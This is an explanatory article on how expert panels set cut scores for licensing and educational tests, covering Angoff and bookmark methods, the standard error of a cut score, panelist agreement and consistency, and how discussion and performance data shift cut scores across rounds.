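# Internal Consistency of Standard-Setting Panels and the Standard Error of a Cut Score

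## How a panel sets a cut score and why the result is uncertain

A cut score is a point on a test's scale that separates two categories of test taker. Anyone who scores at or above it goes into the higher category (pass, proficient, licensed). Schools use cut scores to report whether pupils read at grade level, and licensing boards use them to decide who may enter a profession. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, cite estimates that more than 1,100 professions in the United States require a license and that about 30 percent of the country's workers need one.

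To set a cut score, an organization convenes a panel of experts, asks them how well a test taker must perform to deserve the higher category, and turns their judgments into a number. This process is called standard setting, and the experts are called panelists, judges or raters. The number is a recommendation, which the licensing board or education authority may adopt, change or reject. A different group of experts would probably have produced a different number, and the standard error of the cut score expresses how much the number would typically vary between panels. The same uncertainty arises when a few specialists decide what test score marks a dangerous capability in an AI model, at which a developer or regulator would require stronger safeguards.

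### An Angoff study, step by step

The most heavily researched procedure is named after William Angoff, who described the version now in use in a footnote to a 1971 chapter on test scales. It starts with a performance level description, a written account of what people in a category know and can do. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie reproduce the descriptions for fourth-grade reading from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US survey of pupils' achievement. A pupil at the basic level understands the overall meaning of a text and makes fairly obvious connections to their own experience. A proficient pupil also draws inferences and conclusions. Educators usually write these descriptions, and policymakers approve them before the panel starts work.

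The panelists then imagine a borderline examinee, a test taker who only just belongs in the higher category. They often take the test themselves first, and they discuss what such a person could and could not do. Much of the later disagreement starts at this step. If the description is only a few sentences long, each panelist may picture a slightly different person. A longer description will not fit real test takers exactly, because those who reach the cut score will lack some of the listed skills and have others that the list reserves for a higher category.

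Each panelist then estimates, for each item on the test, the chance that the borderline examinee answers correctly. Many organizers ask the panelist to imagine 100 borderline examinees and say how many would get the item right. The sum of the estimates is that panelist's cut score. Cizek, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, works through an example with 13 panelists and 10 items. The first panelist's initial estimates were 90, 80, 90, 70, 90, 60, 90, 80, 80 and 60 percent, which add up to 7.9 items, or 79 percent. The tenth panelist's cut score was 57 percent and the thirteenth's was 82 percent. The average over all 13 was 72.6 percent.

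Most organizers then hold a second round. They show the panelists how their estimates compare with those of the rest of the panel, and often also what share of real examinees answered each item correctly and how many people would pass at the provisional cut score. The panelists may discuss these figures before judging every item again. In Cizek's example, the tenth panelist moved up from 57 to 63 in the second round and the thirteenth came down from 82 to 79. The average rose only slightly, from 72.6 to 73.8, while the standard deviation of the 13 individual cut scores fell from 6.90 to 4.65. The final average is the panel's recommendation. In this example it equals 7.38 of the 10 items, so a candidate would need to answer 8 correctly.

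Some critics doubt that people can do what the method requires. A 1993 report for the National Academy of Education examined its use on the National Assessment and called it "fundamentally flawed" because panelists may be unable to picture a borderline examinee or to keep that picture in mind while they judge item after item. Cizek replied three years later that researchers had hardly tested these claims, and he expected the method to stay in wide use. Impara and Plake reported a relevant test in 1998. Teachers who knew both the examination and the pupils still predicted poorly what share of borderline pupils would answer an item correctly.

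### The bookmark method

In the bookmark method, which Lewis, Mitzel and Green introduced in 1996, panelists mark a place in a booklet of test items instead of estimating percentages. The organizer orders the items from easiest to hardest, using difficulty figures from real examinees' answers. Each panelist reads forward and places a marker where the borderline examinee's chance of success drops below a fixed value, usually 0.67. A statistical model then converts the marker into the level of ability at which an examinee has exactly that chance on the marked item. Under the Rasch model, the simplest in common use, this ability equals the item's difficulty plus ln(0.67/0.33), or 0.708 units on the model's scale. The organizer averages the panelists' ability levels and converts the average into test points. *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons,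 2004) gives an example in which twelve panelists all put their markers on page 2, 5 or 6, yet the cut score came to about 15 points out of 50, because an examinee at that level also earns points on later, harder items. The value of 0.67 is a convention. With 0.50 in its place, the same markers would give a Rasch cut score 0.708 units lower. In principle panelists would compensate by marking a later page, but Cizek and colleagues treat it as an open question whether people can use one such value better than another.

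### The standard error of the cut score

Suppose an organization could repeat a standard setting many times, each time with new panelists of the same kind and the same procedure. The cut scores would scatter, and their standard deviation is the standard error of the cut score. In practice most organizations have one panel and must estimate the scatter from the disagreement inside it. The simplest estimate divides the standard deviation of the panelists' individual cut scores, *s*, by the square root of their number, *n*:

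standard error = *s* / √*n*

If five panelists recommend cut scores of 58, 62, 65, 70 and 75, the mean is 66. The squared distances of the scores from the mean add up to 178. Dividing by four (one less than the number of panelists) gives 44.5, whose square root is the standard deviation, 6.7. Dividing 6.7 by √5 gives a standard error of 3.0. A second panel of five from the same pool could easily recommend 63 or 69.

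The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of panelists, so halving it takes four times as many. Reducing it from 3.0 to 1.5 would take 20 panelists who disagree as much as the first five did. Zieky and Perie report that research supports panels of 10 to 15. At the same level of disagreement, panels of that size would have standard errors between 2.1 and 1.7.

Cizek, following the measurement specialist Richard Jaeger, notes that the formula holds when panelists are drawn from a population at random, independently of one another and with equal probability. Real panels seldom meet this condition. Organizers mostly invite people they know of who can spare two days, and feedback and discussion then make later judgments dependent on one another. In the 13-panelist example, the formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points after the first round and 1.3 after the second. The panelists'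 judgments had moved closer together, but the formula cannot show whether a new panel's cut score would also be closer to theirs.

The standard error of a cut score is different from the standard error of measurement, which often appears in test reports and describes the uncertainty in one test taker's score. If a person took many equivalent versions of a test, their scores would vary a little, and the standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of those scores. Making the test longer reduces it, but adding panelists has no effect on it.

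Random measurement error moves some candidates near the cut score above it and others below it, while an error in the cut score affects everyone in the same direction. If one panel sets the cut score at 66 where comparable panels would on average have set it at 63, every candidate who scores 63, 64 or 65 will fail until someone revises it. When both errors matter and are independent, the squares of their standard errors add. With a standard error of measurement of 4 points and a standard error of the cut score of 3, the distance between a candidate's score and the cut score has a standard error of √(16 + 9), or 5 points.

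### Whether there is a true cut score to estimate

The word "error" suggests that there is a correct value, which the panel missed. Early researchers assumed this, often without saying so. In 1989 Jaeger described their assumption: setting a standard was like estimating a quantity in a population, so there was a right answer for the panel to find. By then the assumption had been in doubt for a decade. In 1978 Gene Glass had attacked all standard setting as arbitrary, and his opponents had replied that a judgment can be arbitrary, in the sense that somebody has to make it, without being capricious. Lorrie Shepard located the standard in the minds of the judges, and Jaeger came to agree that if a right answer exists, it exists only there.

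Cizek went further and defined standard setting by its procedure. Borrowing from the legal idea of due process, he said that a panel sets a standard when it properly follows a rational system of rules, laid down in advance, that produces a number dividing two levels of performance. The definition does not mention a true value. Cizek and colleagues later acknowledged that it has a gap, since due process in law also requires a fair result, and a panel might follow every rule and still produce an unfair one. Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, by contrast treated the number, or passing score, as a point on a test scale that represents a performance standard, the level of competence that a purpose requires. A panel can translate the performance standard into a passing score well or badly, even though the performance standard is itself a policy choice.

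Specialists largely agree that there is no true cut score. Zieky and Perie say so directly, and Cizek and colleagues describe it as widely accepted that panels do not search for a boundary that already exists. The standard error is still meaningful because its definition requires only a population of panels that the organization might equally well have convened, and the average cut score over all of them. If a true cut score did exist, the standard error would give the typical size of the chance part of a panel's error. Even without one, it measures how much a candidate's result depends on which qualified people accepted the invitation to serve. That dependence should concern anyone who values due process, because a rule gives candidates little protection when its outcome depends on who was on the panel.

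On either view, replication cannot show that a cut score is accurate. Cizek and colleagues point out that even when two methods yield the same cut score, the agreement establishes only precision. They give an example using a variant of the Angoff method in which panelists answer yes or no to whether the borderline examinee would get each item right. If a borderline examinee has a 70 percent chance on every item, each panelist, reasoning correctly, answers yes every time. The panel then recommends a perfect score as the cut, although a borderline examinee would earn 70 percent on average. Every further panel would repeat this result, so the standard error would be zero.

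### Internal evidence and what testing programs should report

Kane sorted the evidence for a cut score into three kinds. Procedural evidence concerns how the organizers chose and trained the panel and whether they carried out the method as planned. External evidence comes from outside the study, such as results from a different standard-setting method or test takers' performance elsewhere. Internal evidence comes from the judgments themselves and includes the precision of the cut score. Cizek and colleagues also include the consistency of each panelist, the consistency of panelists with one another, and the share of examinees whom a repeated application of the cut score would classify the same way. To estimate the standard error, researchers use agreement among panelists, stability across rounds, generalizability theory (a statistical framework that splits the variation in judgments by source)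 and replication with separate panels. Good internal evidence does not make up for a badly chosen panel, but poor internal evidence is enough to put a cut score in doubt, because a number that would change greatly with another panel can hardly represent any particular level of competence.

The professional rules on reporting are in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association, and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish together. AERA lists the 2014 edition as current, and a joint committee is revising it (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). Under Standard 5.21 of the 2014 edition, quoted in *Norms and Standardized Scores*, testing programs should clearly document the rationale and procedures behind any cut score. The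 commentary adds that programs should report how much panelists varied, where applicable, and should estimate, whenever feasible, how much the cut score would change if a comparable panel repeated the procedure.

In the passages that Cizek and colleagues quote, the 1999 edition also called for a report of the level of agreement among expert judges, and for a panel large and representative enough to give reasonable assurance that a repetition would not change the results greatly. Neither edition sets a maximum for the standard error of the cut score, and the qualifier "whenever feasible" leaves room for a program with a single panel to publish its standard error of measurement near the cut score, as the *Standards* also recommend, without indicating how much another panel's cut score would have differed. Zieky and Perie's advice that programs keep every panelist's ratings from every round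 partly fills this gap, because an outsider can calculate the simple standard error from those ratings alone.

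## Agreement among panelists and consistency within each panelist

There are two ways to check a panel's ratings. The first compares the panelists with one another to see whether they set similar cut scores and find the same items easy or hard. The second examines whether all of a single panelist's judgments could describe the same borderline examinee. A panel can do well on one check and badly on the other.

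### How far apart panelists' cut scores lie

The spread of the individual cut scores is the most direct measure of agreement, because the simple standard error is calculated from it. Shulruf, Coombes and colleagues (2018), in *Cut-scores revisited*, measured this spread among 17 experienced clinical teachers who knew what level to expect of graduating medical students. In a web survey, the teachers saw 20 multiple-choice items from an Australian university's final written examination, and each independently suggested a cut score for the whole set. The suggestions averaged 60.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points. If they were roughly normally distributed, about a third were below 49 or above 72 percent. Dividing 11.4 by √17 gives a standard error of 2.8 points.

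Whether 2.8 points is too much depends on which limit is applied. The Council of Europe's manual for linking language examinations to its proficiency scale lists several. Most specialists agree that the standard error of the cut score should not exceed the test's standard error of measurement. Cohen and colleagues proposed a limit of half the standard error of measurement, Jaeger a quarter of it, and Norcini and colleagues a fixed two items in a hundred. These limits can conflict. On a 20-item test, a simple binomial estimate of the standard error of measurement near a score of 60 percent is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 points. The teachers' 2.8 points is about a quarter of that, so it roughly meets Jaeger's limit but is well above Norcini's limit of 2 points. A short test measures candidates less precisely, so limits tied to the standard error of measurement are easier to meet, even when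 panelists disagree just as much.

### Ranking items alike while setting different cut scores

Angoff panelists rate every item, so researchers can compare their ratings item by item as well as by total. The invented ratings below show why researchers need both comparisons. Each number is the percentage of borderline examinees the panelist expects to answer the item correctly.

| Item | Panelist A | Panelist B | Panelist C |
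|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 75 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 65 | 50 |
| 3 | 65 | 50 | 65 |
| 4 | 50 | 35 | 80 |
| 5 | 40 | 25 | 90 |
| Cut score (average) | 65 | 50 | 65 |

The Council of Europe distinguishes agreement from consistency. Panelists *agree* when they give the same ratings, and they are *consistent* with one another when their ratings rise and fall together. The correlation between panelist A's and panelist B's ratings of the five items is exactly 1, but B expects 15 points less of the borderline examinee on every item, so their cut scores are 65 and 50 percent. Panelists A and C happen to set the same cut score, although the items that A considers easiest are the ones C considers hardest, and the correlation between their ratings is −1.

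Researchers often report an intraclass correlation, which is sensitive to both. In the Council's version, it is the share of all the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between items:

intraclass correlation = item variance / (item variance + panelist variance + residual variance)

The panelist variance arises because some panelists expect more than others overall. The residual covers everything else, such as one panelist finding a particular item unusually hard. For panelists A and B, the three variances are 340, 56 and 0, which gives a coefficient of 0.86. Many readers would consider that good agreement, even though the two cut scores are 15 points apart. Cronbach's alpha, another common coefficient, ignores constant differences between panelists and would equal 1.

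The intraclass correlation also depends heavily on the choice of items. In the Council's worked example, three panelists rate eight items and set cut scores of 53, 51 and 57 percent. The item, panelist and residual variances are 309, 7 and 18, and the intraclass correlation is 0.93. The Council warns that this value is high largely because the items vary widely in difficulty. If the item variance had been a tenth as large and the panelists had disagreed just as much, the coefficient would have been 0.55, but the standard error of the three cut scores would still have been 1.9 points. A high intraclass correlation is therefore weak evidence of a precise cut score, and a program that reports it without the spread of the cut scores omits the more useful figure.

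In some methods, panelists sort items into levels instead of estimating percentages, and researchers count how often two panelists choose the same level. In another of the Council's examples, two panelists make the same choice for 36 of 50 items, or 72 percent. If they had assigned levels at random in the same overall proportions, they would have matched on about 26 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.72 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 0.62. The Council advises against setting a fixed minimum for such figures and prefers to compare pairs of panelists. A panel of 12 has 66 pairs, and someone who misunderstood the instructions will usually have a low average kappa with the other 11. The comparison can fail when a panel splits into two camps that agree internally, because no single person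 stands out.

### Whether one panelist's judgments fit together

Shulruf and colleagues also asked their 17 teachers, about the same 20 items, what the lowest score was that would show beyond doubt that a candidate was competent, and what the highest score was that would show beyond doubt that a candidate was incompetent. The answers averaged 65.4 and 62.7 percent, respectively. The teachers' suggested cut scores averaged 60.5 percent, which is lower than both, so on average they would have passed some candidates whose scores they also regarded as a sure sign of incompetence.

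Shulruf and colleagues propose calculating the cut score from the two extra answers instead. They place it the same number of standard errors above the clear-fail average as below the clear-pass average, which gives 64.4 percent. They argue that people can judge clear cases more easily than borderline ones, but the spread of the answers does not support this. The standard deviation was 13.2 points for a clear pass and 23.1 for a clear fail, compared with 11.4 for the cut score itself. The large spread for a clear fail suggests that the teachers did not all understand that question the same way.

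Ratings of individual items allow a closer check. In *A latent trait method for determining inconsistencies* (1981), van der Linden showed how to compare a panelist's estimates with the actual difficulty of the items. The researcher first fits a statistical model to real examinees' answers. For any level of ability, the model predicts the chance of success on each item. The researcher then adds up the panelist's estimates and finds the ability at which an examinee would be expected to earn that total. This is the borderline examinee whom the panelist's cut score implies. Finally, the researcher compares the model's prediction for that examinee with the panelist's estimate, item by item. The average size of the differences is the error, *E*. An index of consistency, *C*, relates it to *M*, the average of the largest errors that the panelist could have made on each item:

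*C* = 1 − *E* / *M*

A perfectly consistent panelist has a *C* of 1. On a test of two items with difficulties of −1 and +1 on the Rasch scale, a panelist might give each item a 0.60 chance of a correct answer, for a total of 1.20. An examinee with an ability of 0.51 would be expected to earn that total, but would have a 0.82 chance on the easy item and a 0.38 chance on the hard one, so the panelist is off by 0.22 on each. The largest possible errors are 0.82 and 0.62, so *M* is 0.72 and *C* is 0.69.

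The method takes the panelist's total as given, so Panelists A and B in the table could both pass this check with cut scores 15 points apart, and the result would give no reason to prefer either one.

Van der Linden's *Assessing Inconsistencies in Standard Setting with the Angoff or Nedelsky Technique* (1982) reports on panelists who judged a tenth-grade physics test taken by 156 pupils. Eight panelists used the Angoff method and nine used the Nedelsky technique, in which panelists cross out the answers that a borderline examinee would recognize as wrong and assume a blind guess among the rest. Of the 25 items, 18 fitted the model well enough to use. Both groups made serious errors, and the Nedelsky group's were considerably larger.

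*Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* (Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart, 2023) repeated the check at the University of Nottingham. Eight members of the medical faculty rated two 90-item tests that 358 final-year students had taken. The panelists saw no data on the students' performance. The model allowed items to differ in difficulty, in how sharply they separate strong from weak students, and in how easily a student could guess the answer. The average error was about 0.14 on both tests, with individual panelists between 0.10 and 0.16, and the average *C* was 0.78 on one test and 0.79 on the other. The average of the eight estimates for each item correlated with the model's prediction at 0.83 and 0.84 on the two tests. The researchers concluded that the panelists had been fairly consistent.

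The correlations are good evidence that the panel as a whole could tell hard items from easy ones. The *C* values are much weaker evidence, because when most items are of middling difficulty for the borderline examinee, a panelist can get a respectable *C* without discriminating between them at all. For the panelist whom the researchers present as the least consistent on the first test, they list 20 of the 90 items. The panelist's estimates for those 20 average 0.58, and the average error is 0.13, which corresponds to a *C* of 0.79. If the panelist had ignored the content of the items and written 0.58 for every one, the total and the model's predictions would have stayed the same, but the average error would have fallen to 0.10 and *C* would have risen to 0.83.

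### Hard items judged too easy, easy items too hard

Panelists tend to overestimate the borderline examinee's chances on hard items and underestimate them on easy ones, so their estimates bunch toward the middle of the scale. Wyse (2018), in *Rounding in Angoff Ratings*, found this in all four panels he examined, which set cut scores for medical imaging credentials. The 42 panelists rated between 146 and 200 items per examination, in a single round without discussion or feedback. The model's predictions for the borderline examinee varied 2.05 to 2.78 times as much as the panels' average ratings, and correlations between ratings and predictions ranged from 0.54 to 0.77. Although panelists could choose any whole number from 0 to 100, about 91 percent of their ratings ended in 0 or 5. This rounding did not cause the bunching, however, since rounding every rating to the nearest 5 or 10 changed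 the results very little.

Correlations like these are typical. In *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, Bramley (2020) takes 0.6 as representative of published Angoff studies and 0.9 as very optimistic, and traces the evidence for bunched estimates back to 1953. He also simulated panels that had to find the score on a 60-point test that matched a known cut score on another test. With a correlation of 0.9, the panels came within one point of the correct score 75 to 80 percent of the time. With 0.6, they did so only about half the time, and they missed by three points or more in about a quarter of the trials. The simulation left out the bunching, so real panels could do worse.

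Some results are even less favorable. The 26 teachers in Impara and Plake's *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty* (1998) predicted borderline pupils' results poorly. They were more accurate about their pupils as a whole, but still not very accurate. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2*, on a British examination for physicians, cites studies in which panelists without performance data judged item difficulty little better than at random. Panelists who were given the data seemed to copy it. A high correlation between ratings and difficulty is therefore informative only if the panelists had not seen the data beforehand, as at Nottingham.

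Part of the error may come from the panelists' own knowledge. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had panelists answer 45 items before rating them. The panelists gave significantly lower estimates for the items they had answered incorrectly. An expert who finds an item easy may have trouble judging how hard it is for someone who barely qualifies, and an expert who misses an item may assume that nearly everyone else would too.

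Bunching shifts the cut score when the resulting errors do not cancel out across the test. Suppose every panelist's estimate for each item lies halfway between 60 percent and the borderline examinee's true chance of answering correctly. On a test where the borderline examinee would average 60 percent, the overestimates and underestimates balance and the cut score is right. On an easier test, where the same examinee would average 80 percent, the panel recommends 70. Because all the panelists err in the same way, their cut scores can lie close together, and the standard error will not reflect the 10-point mistake.

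A correlation cannot detect bunching either, since it stays the same when a panelist moves every estimate halfway to the middle. Wyse and Babcock (2019), in *A Method for Detecting Regression of Hard and Easy Item Angoff Ratings*, recommend dividing the spread of the model's predictions by the spread of the ratings, as in the ratios of 2.05 to 2.78 above. In one real data set, nearly all panelists improved on the older indices from the first round to the second, but the ratios showed that some were still pulling their estimates toward the middle after feedback.

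### Bookmark booklets of different difficulty

Bookmark panelists make only one judgment per cut score, so inconsistency is almost impossible to detect from their judgments alone. The Council of Europe points out that a bored panelist could place a marker arbitrarily without anyone noticing. For a closely related method, it suggests an extra task in which panelists sort the items by whether a borderline examinee should have mastered them, without seeing any difficulty figures. The organizer then compares this sorting with the one their cut scores imply.

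Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments*, tested the method experimentally instead, by varying the difficulty of the booklets in which panelists placed their markers. A panelist with a fixed idea of the borderline examinee should reach the same cut score with any booklet, because the method converts the marked item into a level of ability. If the items in one booklet run evenly from −2 to +2 on the Rasch scale, and those in another of the same length run evenly from −1 to +3, a consistent panelist would place the marker earlier in the harder booklet. A panelist who chose the same page in both would set a cut score one unit higher with the harder booklet.

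The panelists were not consistent in this sense. Their cut scores differed substantially and systematically with the difficulty of the booklet, and Clauser and colleagues question whether experts can make the judgments that the bookmark method requires. In a second experiment, reported in *The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting*, Baldwin, Margolis and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned panelists to place the marker at either a 0.67 or a 0.80 chance of success. Consistent panelists would have offset the higher value by marking an earlier page, but the two groups' cut scores again differed substantially.

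These experiments are stronger evidence than an ordinary check of agreement because the researchers changed something that should have made no difference. Panelists who all work from the same booklet could agree closely on a cut score that depends heavily on how the organizer happened to assemble the booklet, and their standard error would not include that influence.

### Feedback on consistency

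If inconsistency comes partly from carelessness or misreading, showing panelists their inconsistent ratings should reduce it. Harrison (2015), in *Non-numeric Intrajudge Consistency Feedback in an Angoff Procedure*, tested this in a randomized experiment. Thirty-six people who had taught at secondary level or above rated the items of a vocabulary test in three rounds. After the first and second rounds, half received non-numeric feedback on which of their ratings did not fit with the rest, while the other half did a different task. The feedback group's consistency improved significantly more than the control group's, and the effect was larger after the first round than after the second.

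Harrison's dissertation on the experiment, *The effects of intrajudge consistency feedback in an Angoff standard-setting procedure* (2013), also estimated how the feedback affected the cut score. From the first round to the third, the share of variance in the ratings that neither the items nor the panelists' general severity explained fell from 36 to 23 percent. The standard error of the cut score, for the same 50 items, fell only from 1.49 to 1.38. It fell less because a panelist who rates one item too high and another too low makes two errors that partly cancel in the total, so removing both changes the cut score little. Harrison judged the feedback to be worth about two additional panelists, a modest gain for little effort. Without feedback, the panelists' cut scores drifted further apart.

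Agreement and consistency can also increase together. In *Interjudge Consensus and Intrajudge Consistency* (1990), 11 panelists rated 65 items of a health certification examination and then reviewed a list of everyone's ratings. Each panelist changed at least four ratings, and both their consensus and their individual consistency improved.

### What agreement is evidence of

When panelists who worked independently set similar cut scores and rank the items in a similar order, they probably understood the task the same way and pictured a similar borderline examinee. Wide disagreement would suggest that the performance level description was vague or the training inadequate.

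Agreement among panelists is weak evidence that their common answer is right. In a standard-setting seminar that the Council of Europe describes, 34 panelists assigned a language item to one of six levels, from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced. Half chose A2, and only one chose a C level. The test results supported that one panelist's judgment, since learners at the A levels could not solve the item and fewer than 60 percent of those at the C levels could. At Nottingham, the least and most consistent panelists on the first test estimated that a borderline examinee had an 80 and a 75 percent chance, respectively, of answering one item correctly. The model put those chances at 31 and 36 percent. The panelists' estimates were within 5 points of each other but roughly 40 to 50 points above the students' actual performance.

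Discussion can make this harder to see. *Insights into the Angoff method* cites a study in which discussion narrowed the spread of panelists' estimates but brought them no closer to the proportion of examinees who answered correctly. Shulruf and colleagues think some of the spread reflects panelists' expertise and opinions, and that organizers should consider this before trying to reduce it. In the Council's example, the lone panelist would have been the obvious person to persuade.

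Agreement within one panel also doesn't show that another panel would reach the same view. Colleagues who trained together and teach the same students may agree because of that shared background, and experts from elsewhere may agree just as closely on a different number. If the individual cut scores in each of two ten-member panels had a standard deviation of 3 points, each panel's average would have a standard error of 0.9. The two averages could still differ by 8 points, and no one could detect that difference from one panel's ratings alone.

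## Stability of the cut score across rounds

Panelists' individual cut scores are usually closer together in the last round than in the first. Panelists may have corrected mistakes, but they may also have deferred to one another, in which case a new panel's cut score is as hard to predict as before.

### What happens between rounds

*Estimating the Standard Error of the Judging* (MacCann and Stanley, 2004) describes a fairly full sequence of rounds used for school examinations in New South Wales, Australia. Six to nine experienced teachers set five cut scores that divide students into six bands. In the first round, each teacher works alone. The teachers then see everyone's results, discuss them freely, and learn how students who earned a given mark on an item did on the whole paper. After a second round, they read complete scripts from students whose totals were close to the provisional cut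 scores, and they may revise their judgments one last time. Unlike many panels, they do not learn what share of students would fall in each band.

Ricker (2006) writes in *Setting Cut-Scores*, a review of the Angoff method, that the discussion and the performance data are both meant to increase agreement among panelists. A smaller spread therefore shows only that these steps worked as intended, not that the cut score is more precise.

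The panel's average can also move, sometimes by a lot. In *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, a study of the Korean Medical Licensing Examination, panelists completed five rounds of the yes/no version of the Angoff method. Their cut score fell from 217 of the 320 questions (67.8 percent) to 198 (61.9 percent), with little change in the last two rounds, while its standard error gradually shrank. Stopping after one round would have required candidates to answer 19 more questions correctly, a difference that a standard error calculated from the fifth round does not reflect. The yes/no format may explain some of the movement. Ricker cites a comparison by Chinn and Hertz in which yes/no cut scores were less stable over rounds than percentage estimates and changed far more in response to performance data.

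### How discussion and data move the cut score

A meta-analysis of about 30 years of research on the Angoff method separated the effects of three common steps. Panelists who worked from a common definition of the borderline examinee agreed more closely. Discussion raised the cut score and increased agreement, while data on how examinees performed lowered the cut score. Panels that used a common definition and later discussed their estimates tended to set the highest cut scores, with the closest agreement.

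These are systematic effects, so adding panelists does not remove them. Two programs could draw panelists from the same pool for the same test and still tend toward different cut scores because one held a discussion and the other handed out data. The standard error does not include this difference, since it measures only how much the cut score would vary if the same procedure were repeated.

The direction of the shift is harder to predict within a single program. Margolis (2011), in *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores*, analyzed 18 panels for three medical licensing examinations. After panelists received performance data, the cut score changed significantly in every panel, but not systematically in one direction, and the standard deviation fell in all 18. Saunders and Linton, in *The Effect of Examinee Pass/Fail Information on the Level of Passing Score*,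 showed panelists how many examinees would pass at each possible cut score. Across seven cases, they found no consistent effect on the average, but the spread consistently fell.

Repetition alone does not seem to produce this convergence, since the control group in Harrison's experiment drifted apart.

### Whether the estimates become more accurate

Brian Clauser and colleagues, in the discussion study cited in *Insights into the Angoff method*, found that panelists came to agree more closely without becoming more accurate. The panelists saw no test data during the discussion, so they could share little besides opinions. A second round simulated in *Insights into the Angoff method*, also without test data, added almost nothing to precision.

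Discussion among people who know something relevant can still help. *Wise teamwork* (2021) compared 969 face-to-face laboratory discussions with simple averages of the members' initial answers. Whether discussion improved accuracy depended on the group's confidence, particularly on whether its more confident members were also more accurate. A standard-setting panel cannot check this because there is no answer key for its judgments.

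Performance data have a larger effect than discussion. In *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* (Novaković, 2008), seven panelists rated two vocational tests at home and then attended a meeting on each. They only discussed the items at one meeting, but at the other they also saw the percentage of all candidates who had answered each item correctly.

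| | Discussion only (27 items) | Discussion and data (28 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of estimates changed per panelist | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Correlation with borderline candidates' results, before and after | 0.23, 0.19 | 0.60, 0.79 |
| Cut score, before and after | 21, 21 | 20, 19 |
| Borderline candidates' average score | 17.9 | 17.6 |

The data improved the panelists' ranking of the items but moved the cut score by only one mark, leaving it above what borderline candidates scored. Even the better ranking is weak evidence that the data helped, because the results the panelists had just seen included those of the borderline candidates. The same seven people had also attended the discussion-only meeting an hour earlier and may have learned from it.

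*Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise* (Clauser, Mee and Baldwin, 2009) reports two studies, for a medical licensing examination, of whether panelists weigh performance data or merely follow them. The panelists received accurate data for some items and deliberately altered data for others, and they changed their estimates substantially in both cases. A panel can therefore converge on wrong figures as well as right ones, and the final spread of its estimates does not show which has happened. This matters in practice because organizers sometimes have data only from a small or unusual group of candidates, and any error in the data pulls every panelist's estimates in the same direction.

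Other panelists have been harder to sway. Ricker reports that panelists studied by Norcini, Shea and Kanya used the data only about a quarter of the time, mostly to revise very high or very low estimates. Peabody (2014), in *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges*, showed panelists inverted figures, so an item that 10 percent of borderline candidates should answer correctly appeared as one that 90 percent would. These panelists worked online, without discussion, and answered each item before rating it. Those who answered an item correctly tended to keep to their own sense of its difficulty. This protected them from false data, but it would also make accurate data less useful to an expert who finds a hard item easy.

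### Why the usual formula fails after discussion

The usual formula assumes that errors are independent and therefore partly cancel when averaged. In the invented example below, eight panelists set individual cut scores, see the average, and each move halfway toward it.

| | Individual cut scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 52, 56, 60, 62, 66, 68, 72, 76 | 64 | 8.07 | 2.85 |
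| Round 2 | 58, 60, 62, 63, 65, 66, 68, 70 | 64 | 4.04 | 1.43 |

The formula's standard error is half as large in the second round as in the first, although the panelists have learned nothing new about the test or the examinees. Such a reduction would ordinarily take 32 independent panelists instead of eight. If many more panels of eight behaved the same way, each panel's second-round mean would equal its first-round mean, so cut scores would vary as much across panels after the second round as before it. The standard error is therefore still about 2.85. If the panelists had moved all the way to the average, the formula would have given zero.

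The missing error is in the correlation between panelists. After everyone has moved toward a common average, a panelist from a severe panel is likely to be severe too, because the colleagues' severity is now part of that person's own rating. If *ρ* is the correlation between two members of the same panel and *n* the number of members, then

true standard error ≈ (*s* / √*n*) × √[(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*)]

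If panelists rate independently, *ρ* is zero and no correction is needed. If each of eight panelists moves halfway to the panel mean, the correlation is 3/11, or about 0.27, and the correction factor is exactly 2. One panel's ratings are not enough to estimate *ρ*, because *ρ* describes how panels differ from one another.

MacCann and Stanley call standard errors based on later rounds "virtually meaningless" for this reason. In some courses for the state's Year 12 certificate, all the panelists had settled on the same cut score by the last round. *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* describes a more direct comparison by Tannenbaum and Kannan (2015), who used two independent panels for each of nine teacher-licensing tests and found that discussion did not affect how consistent the panels were with each other.

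Ricker records two replies to MacCann and Stanley. One is that panelists are not fully independent even in the first round, because they have all had the same training. This is true, but it makes the first-round figure less trustworthy without supporting the later ones. The other is that organizers can reduce the dependence by asking panelists to make their later ratings privately. Privacy removes the pressure to conform in public, but it does not undo the group's earlier influence. In *Effect of Group Performance on Subsequent Individual Performance*, people who had reached a consensus on one set of judgments later used more similar strategies on a related set that they judged alone. Something similar may have happened in *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, a study for the Korean nursing examination. On the first mock exam, the panelists' first-round ratings had a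 standard deviation above 20 points for 36 items. On the second, after the panelists had completed the whole process once, only 3 items had a first-round spread that wide.

### When convergence is a real improvement

Discussion can also remove errors. Suppose six of eight panelists set cut scores of 57, 59, 61, 63, 65 and 67. The other two misread the instructions, rate the average examinee instead of the borderline one, and arrive at 80 and 84. The mean is 67, and the formula gives a standard error of 3.5. During the discussion the two notice their mistake, rate the items again, and set cut scores of 60 and 64. The other six change nothing. The mean falls to 62 and the standard error to 1.2.

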